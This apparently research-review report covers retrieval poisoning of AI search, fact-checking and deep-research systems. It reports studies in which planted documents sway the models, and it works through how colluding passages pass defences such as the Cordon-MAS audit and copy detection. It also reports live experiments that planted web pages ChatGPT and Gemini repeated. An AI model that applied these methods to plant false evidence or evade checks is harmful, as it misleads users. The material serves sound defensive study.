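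The copies still did harm because the model rarely gave the right answer, though it rarely gave the attacker's either. On the full set, its accuracy fell from 46.7% with no attack to 18.9% with six reworded passages. Most of those failures would serve an attacker who only wants to keep people from the truth, but the usual attack success rate leaves them out. The scoring exaggerates the damage somewhat because it required an exact match, so it counted some right answers in unexpected wording as "some other answer".

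When six passages supported the false answer and two supported the right one, the model gave the false answer less than a quarter of the time. Language models do not simply count passages, so a majority of false passages does not guarantee that an attack will succeed against a model that reads all the passages together. If the model instead answered from each passage separately and the most common answer won, the false answer would win whenever the model drew it from at least three of the six passages, since only two passages supported the right one.

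Even a vote that merged passages with similar reasoning would have trouble if the planted passages gave different reasons for the same wrong answer. When Li and colleagues used three passages that supported one wrong answer on mutually incompatible grounds, attack success on the undefended system rose from 55.8% to 67.8%. Incompatible evidence for one answer apparently influenced the model's output more than three versions of the same story did.

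### Agents that check a claim in parts

Some fact-checking agents split a claim into smaller questions, search for evidence on each and combine the findings. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Fact2Fiction*, attacked two of these agents, DEFAME and InFact, and found that splitting the claim gives some protection. One claim was that Sean Connery had written a letter refusing to appear in an Apple commercial. An attacker might plant a statement that his friends confirm the letter. But the agent also asks where the story first appeared, which the planted statement doesn't address, and genuine evidence traces the story to Scoopertino, a satirical website.

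In one test, the PoisonedRAG attack added planted items equal to 8% of the honest evidence and reversed 57.4% of the verdicts of a simple fact-checker that searched only for the whole claim. It also reversed 42.4% of the verdicts of DEFAME and 45.3% of those of InFact, two other fact-checkers.

He and colleagues then designed an attack, Fact2Fiction, that plants evidence on each of the smaller questions and keeps the false answers consistent with one another. It also uses the explanations that fact-checkers publish with their verdicts, which show what evidence the verdicts were based on. Among claims that the agents had judged correctly before the attack, Fact2Fiction reversed 42.4% of DEFAME's verdicts and 46.0% of InFact's with planted items equal to only 1% of the honest evidence, compared with 33.5% and 35.8% for PoisonedRAG.

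Each claim had its own evidence collection, averaging 823 items, so 1% was about eight. Those items made up 64.8% of the search results in DEFAME and only 25.4% in InFact, yet slightly more of InFact's verdicts changed. An attacker does not need a majority of all the evidence an agent reads if the planted items dominate the questions that decide the verdict. In another test that supports this reading, the researchers spread the planted items evenly over the questions instead of favouring the important ones, and the attack's success rate fell to 34.6% for DEFAME and 33.6% for InFact.

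Splitting a claim into parts is a safeguard because an error in one part should conflict with the findings on another. But an attacker who can reach all the parts can make them consistent, as with the altered electricity meters.

### Research tools that write long reports

Deep-research tools plan an investigation, search in several rounds and write a long report. In *Is Deep Research Reliable?* (July 2026), Zhu, Li and colleagues gave 100 research tasks to two open-source tools, DeerFlow and WebThinker, each running on three language models. For every task, they prepared documents that supported one false conclusion. No report reached that conclusion without these documents, but 54.7% of reports adopted it when one of them was in the search results.

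False corroboration from further documents added little because these tools seldom required a second source. The average was 59.5% with two documents, 61.0% with three and 58.3% with five. Google's Gemini Deep Research, however, adopted the false conclusion in 27% of reports with one document and 54% with three. Agreement between the documents may have caused the increase, or the tool may simply have been more likely to use at least one document when there were three. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations.

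When a document arrived and what it looked like mattered more than the number of documents. Adoption averaged 40.5% when the false material arrived before the research began and 85.5% when it arrived just before the tool wrote its report, with no time left to find contrary evidence. Documents that looked like research papers led to adoption in 61.0% of reports, compared with 37.5% for social media posts.

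Zhu and colleagues also instructed DeerFlow to treat what it found as unverified until a primary source or independent, reliable evidence supported it. Adoption fell from 60–76% to 37–57%, depending on the language model. As an alternative, they had a second agent check the finished report claim by claim, which reduced adoption to 20–58%.

Using both defences worked best for two of the models, but for the third, adoption was 62%, higher than with either defence alone. The second agent searched the same collection as the first, including the planted documents, and the researchers suspect it sometimes found them again and accepted them. If a check uses the same poisoned collection, one planted document can pass as confirmation of another.

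### An audit that rewards agreement

Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) report in *Cordon-MAS* that a model told to look for contradictions often found them and endorsed the false claim anyway. Their defence therefore keeps the original documents away from the model that writes the answer. One agent reduces the documents to short factual claims. A second, the auditor, compares claims from different documents and rejects the risky ones. A third decides whether the remaining claims are enough to answer the question, and a fourth writes the answer from those claims alone.

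The auditor gives each claim a risk score:

R = I × (1 − S)

Here I measures how much the answer would change without the claim, and S is the share of related claims from other documents that agree with it. The auditor rejects any claim with a score above 0.65. If a false claim has an influence (I) of 0.9 and no other document supports it, S is 0, the score is 0.9 and the auditor rejects it.

Now suppose that three of five documents are planted and make the same false claim, while two honest ones deny it. For each false claim, two of the other four documents agree, so S is 0.5 and the score drops to 0.45. The auditor accepts the claim. For each honest claim, only one of the other four agrees, so S is 0.25. If that claim has the same influence, its score is 0.675, and the auditor rejects it, even though it is true. As long as the influence I cannot exceed 1, any claim supported by at least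 35% of the related claims will pass this audit.

In experiments across five collections of questions, Cordon-MAS cut the average success rate of attacks using single planted documents from 27.5% to 2.1%, though it also declined to answer 40% of questions when there was no attack. But when several planted documents supported one another, they got past the auditor in 70.3% of tests and through the whole system in 63.3%.

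Yu and colleagues reduced the problem by having the auditor also use the model's own knowledge to judge whether a claim was plausible. On a collection of scientific claims, this lowered the success rate of mutually supporting documents from 46.9% to 26.5%. This check would help little with an obscure supplier's certificate, because the model knows nothing about it. The researchers conclude that if an attacker controls everything the search returns, the system cannot distinguish collusion from real consensus by comparing those documents. It then needs outside information, such as the provenance of each document.

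### What the tests give the attacker

All of these experiments begin after the attacker has done some of the hardest work.

| Study | What the attacker gets without effort |
|---|---|
| Zou and colleagues | Texts already in the collection, though the search program must still pick them |
| Li and colleagues, main test | Passages already on a shortlist of about 50 candidates for the question |
| Lee and Kim, test of wording | Six of the ten passages that the model reads |
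| He and colleagues | Items already in a small evidence collection for the targeted claim |
| Zhu and colleagues | Documents in the tool's search results or, for Gemini, among files supplied to it |
| Yu and colleagues | Documents that the search program is assumed to retrieve |

Li and colleagues measured the effect of one of these advantages. In their main test, the planted passages skipped the first stage of the search. When the passages were placed in the full collection and had to pass both stages, at least one reached the model in 76.6% of cases, down from 94.1%. All three reached it, forming a majority, in 19.9% of cases, down from 52.9%.

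When a planted passage got through, it was nearly as dangerous as before, and the attack succeeded against the undefended system 51.3% of the time. Multiplying that rate by the share of questions where a planted passage got through shows that the attack reached the model and succeeded on about 39% of all targeted questions, compared with about 54% in the main test. The voting defences also did somewhat better, limiting the attack to a 41.7% success rate when a planted passage got through.

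Even in this harder version, the researchers wrote directly into the collection. An employee with access to a company's files could do the same, so the results may be fairly realistic for that kind of attacker. An outsider who targets a web search service must publish the pages and get the search engine to index them and rank them above honest pages on the same subject. None of these experiments measures how often outsiders succeed at this, so their success rates don't estimate the risk to a live service.

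The choice of questions may bias the results in the other direction. Most questions in Natural Questions and similar test sets are about topics that many genuine documents cover. The Calder Valves certificate is closer to a data void, a topic on which little or no reliable material exists. If the three planted pages are the only ones that mention the certificate, there are no competing pages to outrank or outvote.

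## Can databases detect sources that copy each other?

The voting defences described above use only a few passages about one question. A company that merges several databases knows more about its sources, because each source lists many entries and its accuracy on some of them is evidence about the rest. Software can use this information to detect copiers reliably when they repeat many errors. It detects them much less reliably when sources agree on one planted value and report everything else honestly.

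### Estimating accuracy and truth together

Truth discovery software merges conflicting databases by jointly estimating how accurate each source is and which values are true. *A Survey on Truth Discovery* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2015) gives an example with three sources that list the birthplaces of six politicians. Two sources list Kenya for Barack Obama and one lists Hawaii, so a majority vote picks Kenya. But for four of the other five politicians, two sources agree, and the source that lists Hawaii is in the majority each time. The other two have worse track records, so the software gives them less weight and picks Hawaii.

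One common way to weight a vote uses the source's accuracy A and the number n of possible wrong values. Each source that supports a value multiplies the value's score by

nA / (1 − A)

With ten possible wrong values, a source that is right 97% of the time contributes a factor of 323. Two sources that are each right 60% of the time contribute factors of 15, which multiply to 225, so the single more accurate source outweighs them.

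This assumes that sources make their errors independently. *Integrating Conflicting Data*, a 2009 paper by Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava, gives an example in which they don't. Five sources list the employers of five researchers. Only the first source is right about everyone, and the fourth and fifth copy from the third. A plain vote gets three of the five employers wrong. Weighting by accuracy makes matters worse, because the third source and its copiers are usually in the majority. The software therefore rates them as the most accurate and gives their errors extra weight. In larger simulations with many copiers, three accuracy-weighting methods that ignored copying all did worse than a plain vote.

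### Why a shared error suggests copying

Two accurate, independent sources will often give the same right value, but they will rarely give the same wrong one by chance.

Suppose that sources have an accuracy of 0.8, that there are ten equally likely wrong values, and that a copier copies 80% of its entries and fills in the rest itself. For a single entry, the method of Dong and colleagues gives these probabilities:

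| What the two sources list | If they are independent | If one copies the other | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same true value | 0.8² = 0.64 | 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.768 | 1.2 |
| The same false value | 0.2² / 10 = 0.004 | 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.004 = 0.161 | 40 |
| Different values | 0.356 | 0.2 × 0.356 = 0.071 | 0.2 |

The software multiplies these ratios across all entries both sources cover. One shared error is as strong a sign of copying as about twenty shared truths, but three disagreements are enough to outweigh it.

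To use the table, the software must know which values are false, and to work that out it must know who copied. Dong and colleagues deal with this circularity by repeating the calculation:

1. Assume at first that all sources are equally accurate and all values equally probable.
2. For each pair of sources, calculate the probability that one copies the other.
3. Score each value by the sources that support it, giving less weight to a source that probably copied.
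4. Set each source's accuracy to the average probability of its values.
5. Go back to step 2 with the new estimates, and stop when the accuracies settle.

In step 3, the software counts the sources one at a time. It multiplies each source's vote by 1 − c × P(copying) for every related source already counted, where c is the share of entries that a copier copies. If c is 0.8 and three agreeing sources certainly copy one another, they count as 1 + 0.2 + 0.04 = 1.24 votes. They count as more than one because a copier supplies a fifth of its entries itself. If the probability of copying is only 0.4 for each pair, they count as about 2.14 votes.

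The software has to account for copying, starting in the first round. Otherwise a source with many copiers can win the first vote, and its errors will then look like truths that accurate sources share.

The method works on real data. *Data Fusion* (Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava, 2015) describes a test on listings from 877 online bookstores, in which software had to identify who wrote each book. The researchers checked its answers for 100 books against the names on the covers. A plain vote got 71 right, accuracy weighting 79, copy detection 83, and accuracy weighting combined with copy detection 87.

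Copying also matters in fields where people expect clean data. In *Truth Finding on the Deep Web*, Li, Dong and colleagues (2015) were surprised by how often websites disagreed about share prices and flights. *Scaling up Copy Detection* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2015) reports that the sites gave conflicting values for 70% of the items, and that copy detection fixed half of the errors left by plain voting or accuracy weighting.

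### Ten sources on five state capitals

*Scaling up Copy Detection* illustrates the method with ten sources that list the capitals of five US states. Italics mark the values that the example treats as false.

| Source | New Jersey | Arizona | New York | Florida | Texas |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Trenton | Phoenix | Albany | (none) | Austin |
| 1 | Trenton | Phoenix | Albany | Orlando | Austin |
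| 2 | *Atlantic City* | Phoenix | *New York City* | *Miami* | *Houston* |
| 3 | *Atlantic City* | Phoenix | *New York City* | *Miami* | *Arlington* |
| 4 | *Atlantic City* | Phoenix | *New York City* | Orlando | *Houston* |
| 5 | *Union* | *Tempe* | Albany | Orlando | Austin |
| 6 | (none) | *Tempe* | *Buffalo* | *Palm Bay* | *Dallas* |
| 7 | Trenton | (none) | *Buffalo* | *Palm Bay* | *Dallas* |
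| 8 | Trenton | *Tucson* | *Buffalo* | *Palm Bay* | *Dallas* |
| 9 | Trenton | (none) | (none) | Orlando | Austin |

Sources 2, 3 and 4 copy among themselves, and so do sources 6, 7 and 8. As a result, a plain vote on New York is a three-way tie between Albany, New York City and Buffalo.

Sources 2 and 3 share four values, three of them wrong, and differ on Texas. If each state has fifty possible wrong values and both sources have an accuracy of 0.2, each shared error multiplies the odds of copying by between 46 and 49. Their one shared correct answer, Phoenix, multiplies the odds by about 5, because two sources this inaccurate would seldom both get it right independently. The disagreement over Texas divides the odds by 5. Together, these factors raise the odds about 107,000-fold, and the probability that the two sources are independent falls from 0.8 to 0.00004. Sources 0 and 1 also share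 four values, but all four are right, so their probability of independence falls only from 0.8 to 0.79.

The estimates for New York changed as follows:

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of Albany | 0.07 | 0.77 | 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| Probability of New York City | 0.84 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Estimated accuracy of source 2 | 0.38 | 0.23 | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

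After one round, the software strongly favoured the wrong city. It recovered because sources 2, 3 and 4 had also made mistakes about other states, which lowered their accuracy and exposed the copying. If they had been right about every other capital, the software would have had neither clue.

The example wrongly treats Orlando as the capital of Florida, and the software assigns that answer 92% confidence. The capital is Tallahassee, but none of the ten sources lists it, and truth discovery can only choose among the values it receives.

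### When the software believes the planted value

The software never sees the truth, so it has to weight each shared value by its current belief that the value is true. If P is that belief and both sources have accuracy A, the likelihood ratio for a shared value is

0.2 + 0.8 × [PA + (1−P)(1−A)] / [PA² + (1−P)(1−A)²/n]

where 0.8 is again the share of entries that a copier copies. With ten possible wrong values, a shared value is this much likelier under copying than under independence:

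| Belief that the shared value is true | Sources with accuracy 0.8 | Sources with accuracy 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 40 | 800 |
| 1% | 16 | 1.8 |
| 10% | 3.3 | 1.1 |
| 50% | 1.4 | 1.02 |
| 100% | 1.2 | 1.01 |

When a value is known to be false, two sources sharing it is strong evidence of copying, especially if both are usually accurate. But the evidence weakens quickly as the software assigns the value a higher probability of being true. Two sources that are right 99% of the time would independently make the same mistake about once in 100,000 entries. If the value has even a 1% chance of being true, that possibility explains their agreement far better than a coincidental error does. A good record on other entries therefore makes a shared fabrication harder to detect. Li, Gao and colleagues also note in their survey that looking for common mistakes does not work when sources copy from a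 good source.

Suppose the three websites in the Calder Valves case are the only ones that date its certificate, and each has an accuracy of 0.8. With ten possible wrong dates, software that treated the sites as independent would give the planted date a 99.98% probability. Even if it treated copying as certain, it would count the three sites as 1.24 votes and give the date a probability of about 91%, because no other source contradicts them. When the software rates a date as that likely to be true, the sites' agreement on it is hardly any evidence of copying.

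A second problem is that the method compares whole sources, while the adversary may have planted only one entry in each. The directory and the trade news site gather their other entries separately. If they had 100 other suppliers in common, they would disagree about 36 of them on average, and each disagreement divides the odds of copying by five. The software would correctly conclude that the two sites do not copy each other, and would then count them as two independent sources for the entry that the same person planted in both.

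Dong and colleagues tested their method against adversaries in a simulation with 25 ordinary sources. They added a group of false sources that all gave the same wrong value for one entry. For the other entries, one false source supplied its own values, and the others copied a fixed share of those values and filled in the rest at random.

| Values of the false source that the others copied | Share of other entries copied | False sources needed to change one value |
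|---|---|---|
| All right, or half wrong | 100% | 1,000 were not enough |
| Half wrong | 80% | About 500 |
| Half wrong | 50% | 6 |
| All right | 80% | 4 |

The false sources were easiest to catch when they agreed on everything. Once they disagreed on enough other entries, or were mostly right about them, a handful could outweigh the honest sources. Someone promoting a supplier may need to change only one value. Changing several was harder for the mostly accurate false sources, and it took more than 700 of them to falsify five values. But 100 or fewer of the less accurate ones were enough to falsify 50.

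### Agreement without copying

Sources can also make the same errors because they work in the same way. *Fusing Data with Correlations* (Pochampally, Das Sarma and colleagues, 2015) gives an example in which five programs extract facts from Barack Obama's Wikipedia page. Three programs with similar rules agreed on five statements, of which only three were correct. That is 60%, compared with 57%, 67% and 67% for the programs individually. Two programs that read different parts of the page agreed on only two statements, and both were correct.

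The researchers propose measuring this directly with joint precision and joint recall. The joint precision of a group of sources is the share of the statements they all make that are true, and their joint recall is the share of all true statements that they all make. The three similar programs all found the same 50% of the true statements, compared with about 30% expected if they had been independent. These measures capture links that a search for shared errors would miss, including a tendency to find the same truths. But calculating joint precision requires knowing which past statements were true, and a group's good joint record is little help in detecting the first lie its members tell together.

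Entries that can have several true values, such as a person's professions, are also difficult because two different values can both be true. *SmartMTD* (Fang, 2017) addresses this by using graphs of the relations between sources to estimate reliability and detect malicious agreement.

### Earning trust from a crowd

Crowdsourcing companies face a similar problem when they pay several people to label the same item. In *Data Poisoning Attacks and Defenses to Crowdsourcing Systems*, Fang, Sun and colleagues (2021) studied attacks on numerical labels, such as ratings of how much surprise a text expresses on a scale from −100 to 100. One target was CRH, a truth discovery method that gives more weight to workers whose answers stay close to the combined result.

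The malicious workers in their attack were a minority on every item. They kept their answers within the range that honest workers had given, and they answered much like the majority on items where they had little chance of changing the result. Agreeing with the majority raised their weight on the items where they could change the result. When 20% of workers were malicious, CRH gave them higher weights than it gave honest workers.

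With 10% malicious workers, the average squared change in the targeted results was 93.69, or a typical shift of nearly 10 points on the 200-point scale. At that level, only one malicious worker rated each targeted text, so the shift did not come from false agreement. It shows how an adversary can gain influence by giving honest-looking answers, which would make any later agreement between malicious workers more effective.

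Fang and colleagues tested two defences. One sorts the answers to an item by size, splits them into groups, takes a weighted average of each group and uses the median of those averages. The other removes the workers whose absence would change the results most, but to use it the operator must know that an attack is under way and how many workers are malicious. Both defences reduced the damage but remained vulnerable when the share of malicious workers was high.

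### Many false identities with one value

*Epistemic Typing as a PostgreSQL Table Access Method* (Maguluri, Kommuri and colleagues, 2026) compares coordinated false values with uncoordinated ones. The study used the bookstore listings from the 2009 work and added up to ten false identities for each of 100 books. In the coordinated attack, all of them named the same wrong author. The table shows the percentage of books for which each method still found the right authors. ACCU is the accuracy-weighting part of Dong and colleagues' method, without copy detection, and KNDB is the database that Maguluri and colleagues built.

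| Method | 1 false identity | 3 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthFinder | 53 | 47 | 12 | 1 |
| ACCU | 53 | 53 | 29 | 6 |
| CATD | 55 | 55 | 42 | 10 |
| CRH | 58 | 59 | 59 | 23 |
| KNDB | 63 | 63 | 63 | 63 |

When each false identity named a different wrong author, the four older methods stayed between 53% and 58%, even with ten false identities per book, so coordination caused the collapse. It began at around five identities because only about four listings for a typical book gave the right authors in the same form. Bookstores write the same name in different ways, which splits their votes, while the coordinated false identities all used one form.

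In a second test, about 20 workers had labelled each of 1,000 texts as positive or negative. A few false identities helped ACCU, which labelled 96.4% of the texts correctly with one and 100% with five. Software can infer the right answer from a source that is always wrong about a yes-or-no question, provided it recognises the source as unreliable. With ten false identities, ACCU labelled every text incorrectly, although a typical text had 14 correct labels from honest workers. The false identities never contradicted one another, which probably made them look more accurate than the honest workers, who sometimes disagreed.

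None of the four older methods included copy detection, so these results do not show that it fails against such an attack. The false identities agreed on every entry, and in the 2009 simulation even 1,000 sources that did so could not change one value. Maguluri and colleagues acknowledge that copy detection might raise the number of identities an attacker needs.

KNDB ranks each record by how the information arose, not by how many sources agree. It places direct measurements above values derived from other records, and derived values above a model's inferences. A new identity cannot give itself the top rank. In these tests, the rank depended on a source's track record, such as how many books a store listed or how a worker scored on a separate qualification test. One top-ranked record overrides any number of lower-ranked ones, so adding false identities made no difference.

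The ranking has drawbacks. On the labelled texts, KNDB stayed at 92.7%, below three of the older methods when there were five false identities or fewer. It also scored zero on three tests in which new facts should replace old ones, because it keeps the first of two equally ranked records. An adversary who first builds a good track record can reach the top rank, and Maguluri and colleagues concede that the ranking offers no protection there. Someone who can place an entry in an established directory may not need to build a track record, because the directory already has one.

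## How many planted pages does it take to sway a live AI search service?

A page on an established website can benefit from the site's reputation. Several researchers have tested this on live AI search services such as ChatGPT and Gemini by publishing false pages on the open web and waiting to see whether the services would find them. Laboratory experiments had mostly skipped this step. One page was often enough to sway a service, usually on a topic nobody else had written about. These tests therefore provide less evidence about false corroboration than the number of planted pages might suggest.

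### Gaps in what a search can find

In a data void, where reliable material is scarce or absent, whoever publishes first supplies most of what a search returns. Golebiewski and boyd described the problem for ordinary search engines in a 2019 report. Guerra, Jobe and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs*, adapt the five types of void from that report to AI search:

- **Breaking news.** People search for an event before reliable reports exist. After a mass shooting in Sutherland Springs, Texas, in 2017, false claims blaming left-wing groups appeared online before any official information.
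- **New terms.** Somebody coins a phrase, and at first only that person's pages use it.
- **Outdated terms.** People still search for a phrase that reliable writers have dropped.
- **Fragmented concepts.** Two phrases for the same thing lead to different pages. In 2018, searches for "Vatican sexual abuse" and "Vatican pedophiles" returned separate sets of results.
- **Problematic queries.** A loaded question uses words that reliable sites avoid.

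In most of these cases, the void depends on the wording of the question as much as on the subject.

On an ordinary results page, a reader can see that a search found only a blog and a forum. An AI answer turns the same material into fluent prose, so the reader may not notice how few sources it used. In a data void, where a search finds little on a topic, a planted page doesn't need corroboration because no other page contradicts it.

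### A hot-dog champion on one page

The simplest test used a single page. In early 2026, a technology journalist spent 20 minutes writing a post for his own website about the best tech journalists at eating hot dogs. He ranked himself first, citing a South Dakota championship that doesn't exist. Within 24 hours, ChatGPT, Google's Gemini app and the AI answers at the top of Google Search were repeating the ranking, but Anthropic's Claude was not. *Poisoning AI Training Data* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the journalist's account.

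There was only one page, so agreement between pages cannot explain this result. The services almost certainly found the page by searching. Training is an unlikely explanation, despite the title of Schneier's post, because developers do not normally retrain and release a model within a day.

Some answers noted that the page might be a joke. The journalist then added a line saying it was not satire, and for a while the chatbots seemed to take the page more seriously. This was an informal impression, but a service that responds to such a line is treating a page's claim about itself as evidence that the page is honest.

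By the day of Schneier's post, press coverage of the hoax had filled the void. One of the post's readers asked the chatbot Grok about the ranking that day and got an account of the hoax. Grok was not among the chatbots in the journalist's account, so the results are not directly comparable, but this answer would be expected once honest pages exist.

### A fake disease in blogs and preprints

Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, invented bixonimania, a discolouration of the eyelids supposedly caused by blue light from screens, to show her students how information gets into language models. She deliberately used several kinds of source. Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake* reports that her team published two blog posts and two preprints (papers posted without peer review) in early 2024.

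She explained her reasons in the Scientific American podcast interview *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*. She believed that AI systems rank universities highly as sources and give more weight to people than to companies, so she invented a university and a researcher who worked there. She also knew that developers collect text from blogs and social media, and concluded that she needed "several different sources for it to seem credible for the AI system". Coordinated false corroboration relies on the same reasoning, though her aim was to expose the weakness.

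In April 2024, Microsoft's Copilot called bixonimania "an intriguing and relatively rare condition". Gemini said it was caused by too much exposure to blue light, and ChatGPT told users whether their symptoms might match it.

Osmanovic Thunström may not have needed several sources. The second preprint, *Bixonimania* (Izgubljenovic, Thurberg and Deep, 2024), went online on 6 May, so it cannot have influenced the answers from April. She had expected the preprints to have no effect and the blog posts to be too few to matter, and was surprised when the models picked up both. She did not test a second invented disease described on only one page, so we cannot tell whether the additional pages made a difference.

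Competing material did seem to matter. A user who asked about bixonimania by name was using a word that appeared almost nowhere outside the planted pages. But when Osmanovic Thunström described only the symptoms, the chatbot first suggested conjunctivitis and allergies. It suggested bixonimania only after she ruled out other explanations and mentioned long hours in front of a screen.

The preprints contained obvious jokes, but a program that read only the abstract of *Bixonimania* would have missed them. The lead author's name translates as "lying loser", the text states that the whole paper is made up, and the acknowledgements thank colleagues on the Starship Enterprise. The abstract reads like an ordinary report of a trial in which one group of participants received blue light for twelve hours a day over four weeks. Its oddest detail is the wavelength range it gives for blue light, 500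 to 700 nanometres, which is mostly green to red.

In November 2024, bixonimania gained what looked like independent support. Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra (2024), in *Clinical and Dermoscopic Evaluation of Periorbital Melanosis and Its Psychological Impact*, reported on 250 real patients with dark circles around their eyes. They described bixonimania as an emerging form of the condition and cited the second preprint, but they had no evidence of their own for it. Their data did link longer screen time to darker circles, so a reader could easily have mistaken the claim about bixonimania for one of their findings.

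Osmanovic Thunström said that the citation in a peer-reviewed journal made the models treat the disease as more real, though she gave no measurements in the interview. If she is right, the models treated a repetition of the fabricated claim as independent confirmation. Nobody on her team wrote the journal article, so honest people who do not check their references may add to the few records an adversary plants.

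The journal's editor-in-chief retracted the article on 30 March 2026 because it had three irrelevant references, one of them to a fictitious disease. The three researchers disagree with the decision (*Retraction*, Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra, 2026). The preprint server withdrew the second preprint eleven days later, almost two years after posting it.

### Fifty-six voids with one page each

Guerra and colleagues repeated the single-page test on a larger scale. They drafted 90 fabricated claims about business, health, law, politics and technology, then discarded those that might cause harm or did not fit a void. They published one page of 700 to 1,000 words for each of the remaining 56 claims. One page claimed to explain why small aircraft at the 2026 Singapore Airshow were always red. Unlike the pages in state or criminal campaigns, these were harmless, and the researchers could trace every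 one.

Twenty-five days after publishing the pages, the researchers asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity's Sonar Pro about each claim in neutral, excited and sceptical tones. The planted content appeared in 156 of the 504 responses, or 31%. In 144 of these, the service used the content and linked to the page.

The 31% includes responses that warned the user and seven that only listed a link, so it isn't comparable with the attack success rates in the laboratory experiments, which count false answers. Of the 149 responses that cited or used planted content, 26.8% carried a warning, for example that the claim was unverified. The other 109, about 22% of all responses, passed on planted content without a warning.

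Sceptical questions helped mainly by prompting more warnings. Warnings accompanied 41% of the planted content in answers to sceptical questions and 16% in answers to neutral ones. The planted content still appeared in 28% of responses to sceptical questions, compared with 31% for neutral ones, a difference that could be due to chance.

The choice of site mattered much more. The table shows how often the planted content appeared in each service's responses.

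| Where the page was | ChatGPT | Gemini | Sonar Pro | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Established site (20 pages) | 38% | 78% | 52% | 56% |
| New site, submitted to Google for indexing (21 pages) | 43% | 14% | 30% | 29% |
| New site, not submitted (15 pages) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The pages in the last row filled their voids as completely as the others but had no effect. A void helps an attacker only if their page gets into the search results. The established site was older, had more links from other sites and got its pages indexed automatically, so the experiment can't isolate the reason it was more effective.

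Even on the same site, some claims appeared in responses far more often than others. The claim that green jackets at an AI summit in New Delhi were coordinated political branding appeared in all nine responses about it, while the claim that governments were using 5G towers to move people to rural areas appeared in none. Overall, claims tied to recent news appeared most often and conspiracy theories least often. Guerra and colleagues suggest that the services favour recent pages and are more careful with loaded questions, but they did not test either explanation.

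Each claim had only one page, so agreement between pages played no part in these results. The effect of having no competing pages is less clear. The researchers attached one fabricated claim to a heavily covered story, the Epstein files, and it appeared in only one of nine responses, compared with an average of 29% for pages on the same kind of site. One claim is too few to support a conclusion, and the study had no proper comparison group of well-covered topics. Guerra and colleagues explain that such a comparison would be difficult because results vary so much between topics, even within data voids.

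The results also apply only to people who already use the attacker's vocabulary. Someone would have to come across an invented term such as "algorithmic sanctuary zones" before asking about it. When the researchers added two more phrases from the planted page to each neutral question, the share of responses with planted content rose from 31% to 39%.

### One well-placed article against twenty

Liu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*, published several pages for each claim. They first put 120 questions to ten AI search services, some mainly Chinese and some mainly English, and recorded which websites the answers cited. The 20 most-cited sites accounted for 20.5% to 70.8% of a service's citations. Many of these sites accept posts from the public. Of the 22 publishing platforms the researchers tested, 15 had low or medium barriers both to opening an account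 and to posting.

For each of three topics, the researchers then published nine articles, one on each of nine frequently cited platforms. The articles contained distinctive names and figures, called markers, so that the researchers could recognise their own material in an answer. The table shows the results for the first seven days. The percentages count a service's responses only from the day it first cited one of the articles on that topic.

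| Topic | Services that cited an article | Responses with a citation | Responses with a marker |
|---|---|---|---|
| An invented engineering concept | 8 of 10 | 62.9% | 32.2% |
| Whether AI will replace junior programmers | 3 of 10 | 18.8% | 3.5% |
| An invented keyboard | 3 of 10 | 36.4% | 4.7% |

Across all three topics and the whole week, including the days before a first citation, 17.5% of responses cited a planted article and 7.5% contained a marker.

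Planted pages for the question about programmers had to compete with many honest pages. The keyboard and the engineering concept were both fictitious, but the planted pages about the keyboard were much less effective. One likely reason is that the keyboard questions concerned what to buy, and many real keyboards have reviews. An invented name may still face competing pages if the question also fits real products. Liu and colleagues caution that the topics differed in several ways at once, so they could not isolate the cause.

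Each of the eight services that cited the engineering concept needed to find only one of the nine articles, so they may not have been responding to agreement among them. The services favoured different websites, and publishing on nine platforms made it more likely that an article would appear on a site a given service used. The researchers did not test the concept with a single article.

A follow-up with ten more invented topics suggests that eight services was an unusually high result. The topics included a soymilk shop, a television show and a theme park, and each had three articles on frequently cited platforms. Nine of the ten topics were cited at least once within a week. The tenth, a scented storage box, never appeared, apparently because the services misread its name. The number of services citing a topic ranged from zero to eight, with a median of five. Of the 2,100 responses, 32.4%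 cited a planted article and 28.8% contained a marker. The Chinese service DeepSeek cited none of the ten topics.

To compare the effect of the number of pages with the effect of where they are published, Liu and colleagues chose five little-known travel destinations. For each, they wrote two articles of similar length and structure that made conflicting claims. They published one on a site that AI services often cited and the other on a site that those services seldom or never cited. In all five pairs, the article on the frequently cited site appeared in answers first.

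The researchers then kept adding articles to the less-cited sites. In the most successful case, the services picked up the less-cited side only after it had 20 articles. In the least successful case, 40 articles on a self-hosted blog still had no effect after a week.

The models probably never had to weigh one page against many pages that agreed with each other, because the services most likely did not retrieve the extra articles. Those articles also shared a site with the first, so they would not have looked like independent sources. The researchers measured which side first appeared in an answer, not which side the service treated as true.

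Adding articles to a frequently cited site had more effect. Liu and colleagues invented six similar topics and gave them 1, 2, 5, 10, 15 and 20 articles on one such site. The ten services together cited these articles 24, 61, 65, 80, 98 and 128 times. The topics differed and their articles were published at different times, so the number of articles may not be the only reason for the increase.

The extra articles also may not have influenced more answers. The researchers asked five questions about each topic on each of ten services. If each service answered each question once, there were 50 answers per topic, and the single article appeared in about 24 of them. The 128 citations of the 20 articles could have come from a similar number of answers, with five or six links each. The model's conclusion might then be the same as with one article, but a reader could take the additional links as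 confirmation.

Liu and colleagues deleted the 27 articles from their first experiment after eleven days, but several services still cited some of them over the next four days. They also confirmed one case in which a paid publication service got an invented research topic into an AI search answer.

### Testing independence separately from volume

None of these studies shows that a live service trusted a claim more because several seemingly independent sites agreed on it. The hot-dog ranking and each of the 56 voids had only one page. Bixonimania and the engineering concept appeared in several places, but neither had a single-page version for comparison. Liu and colleagues varied the number of articles in two experiments, but they put all the articles for one side on the same site.

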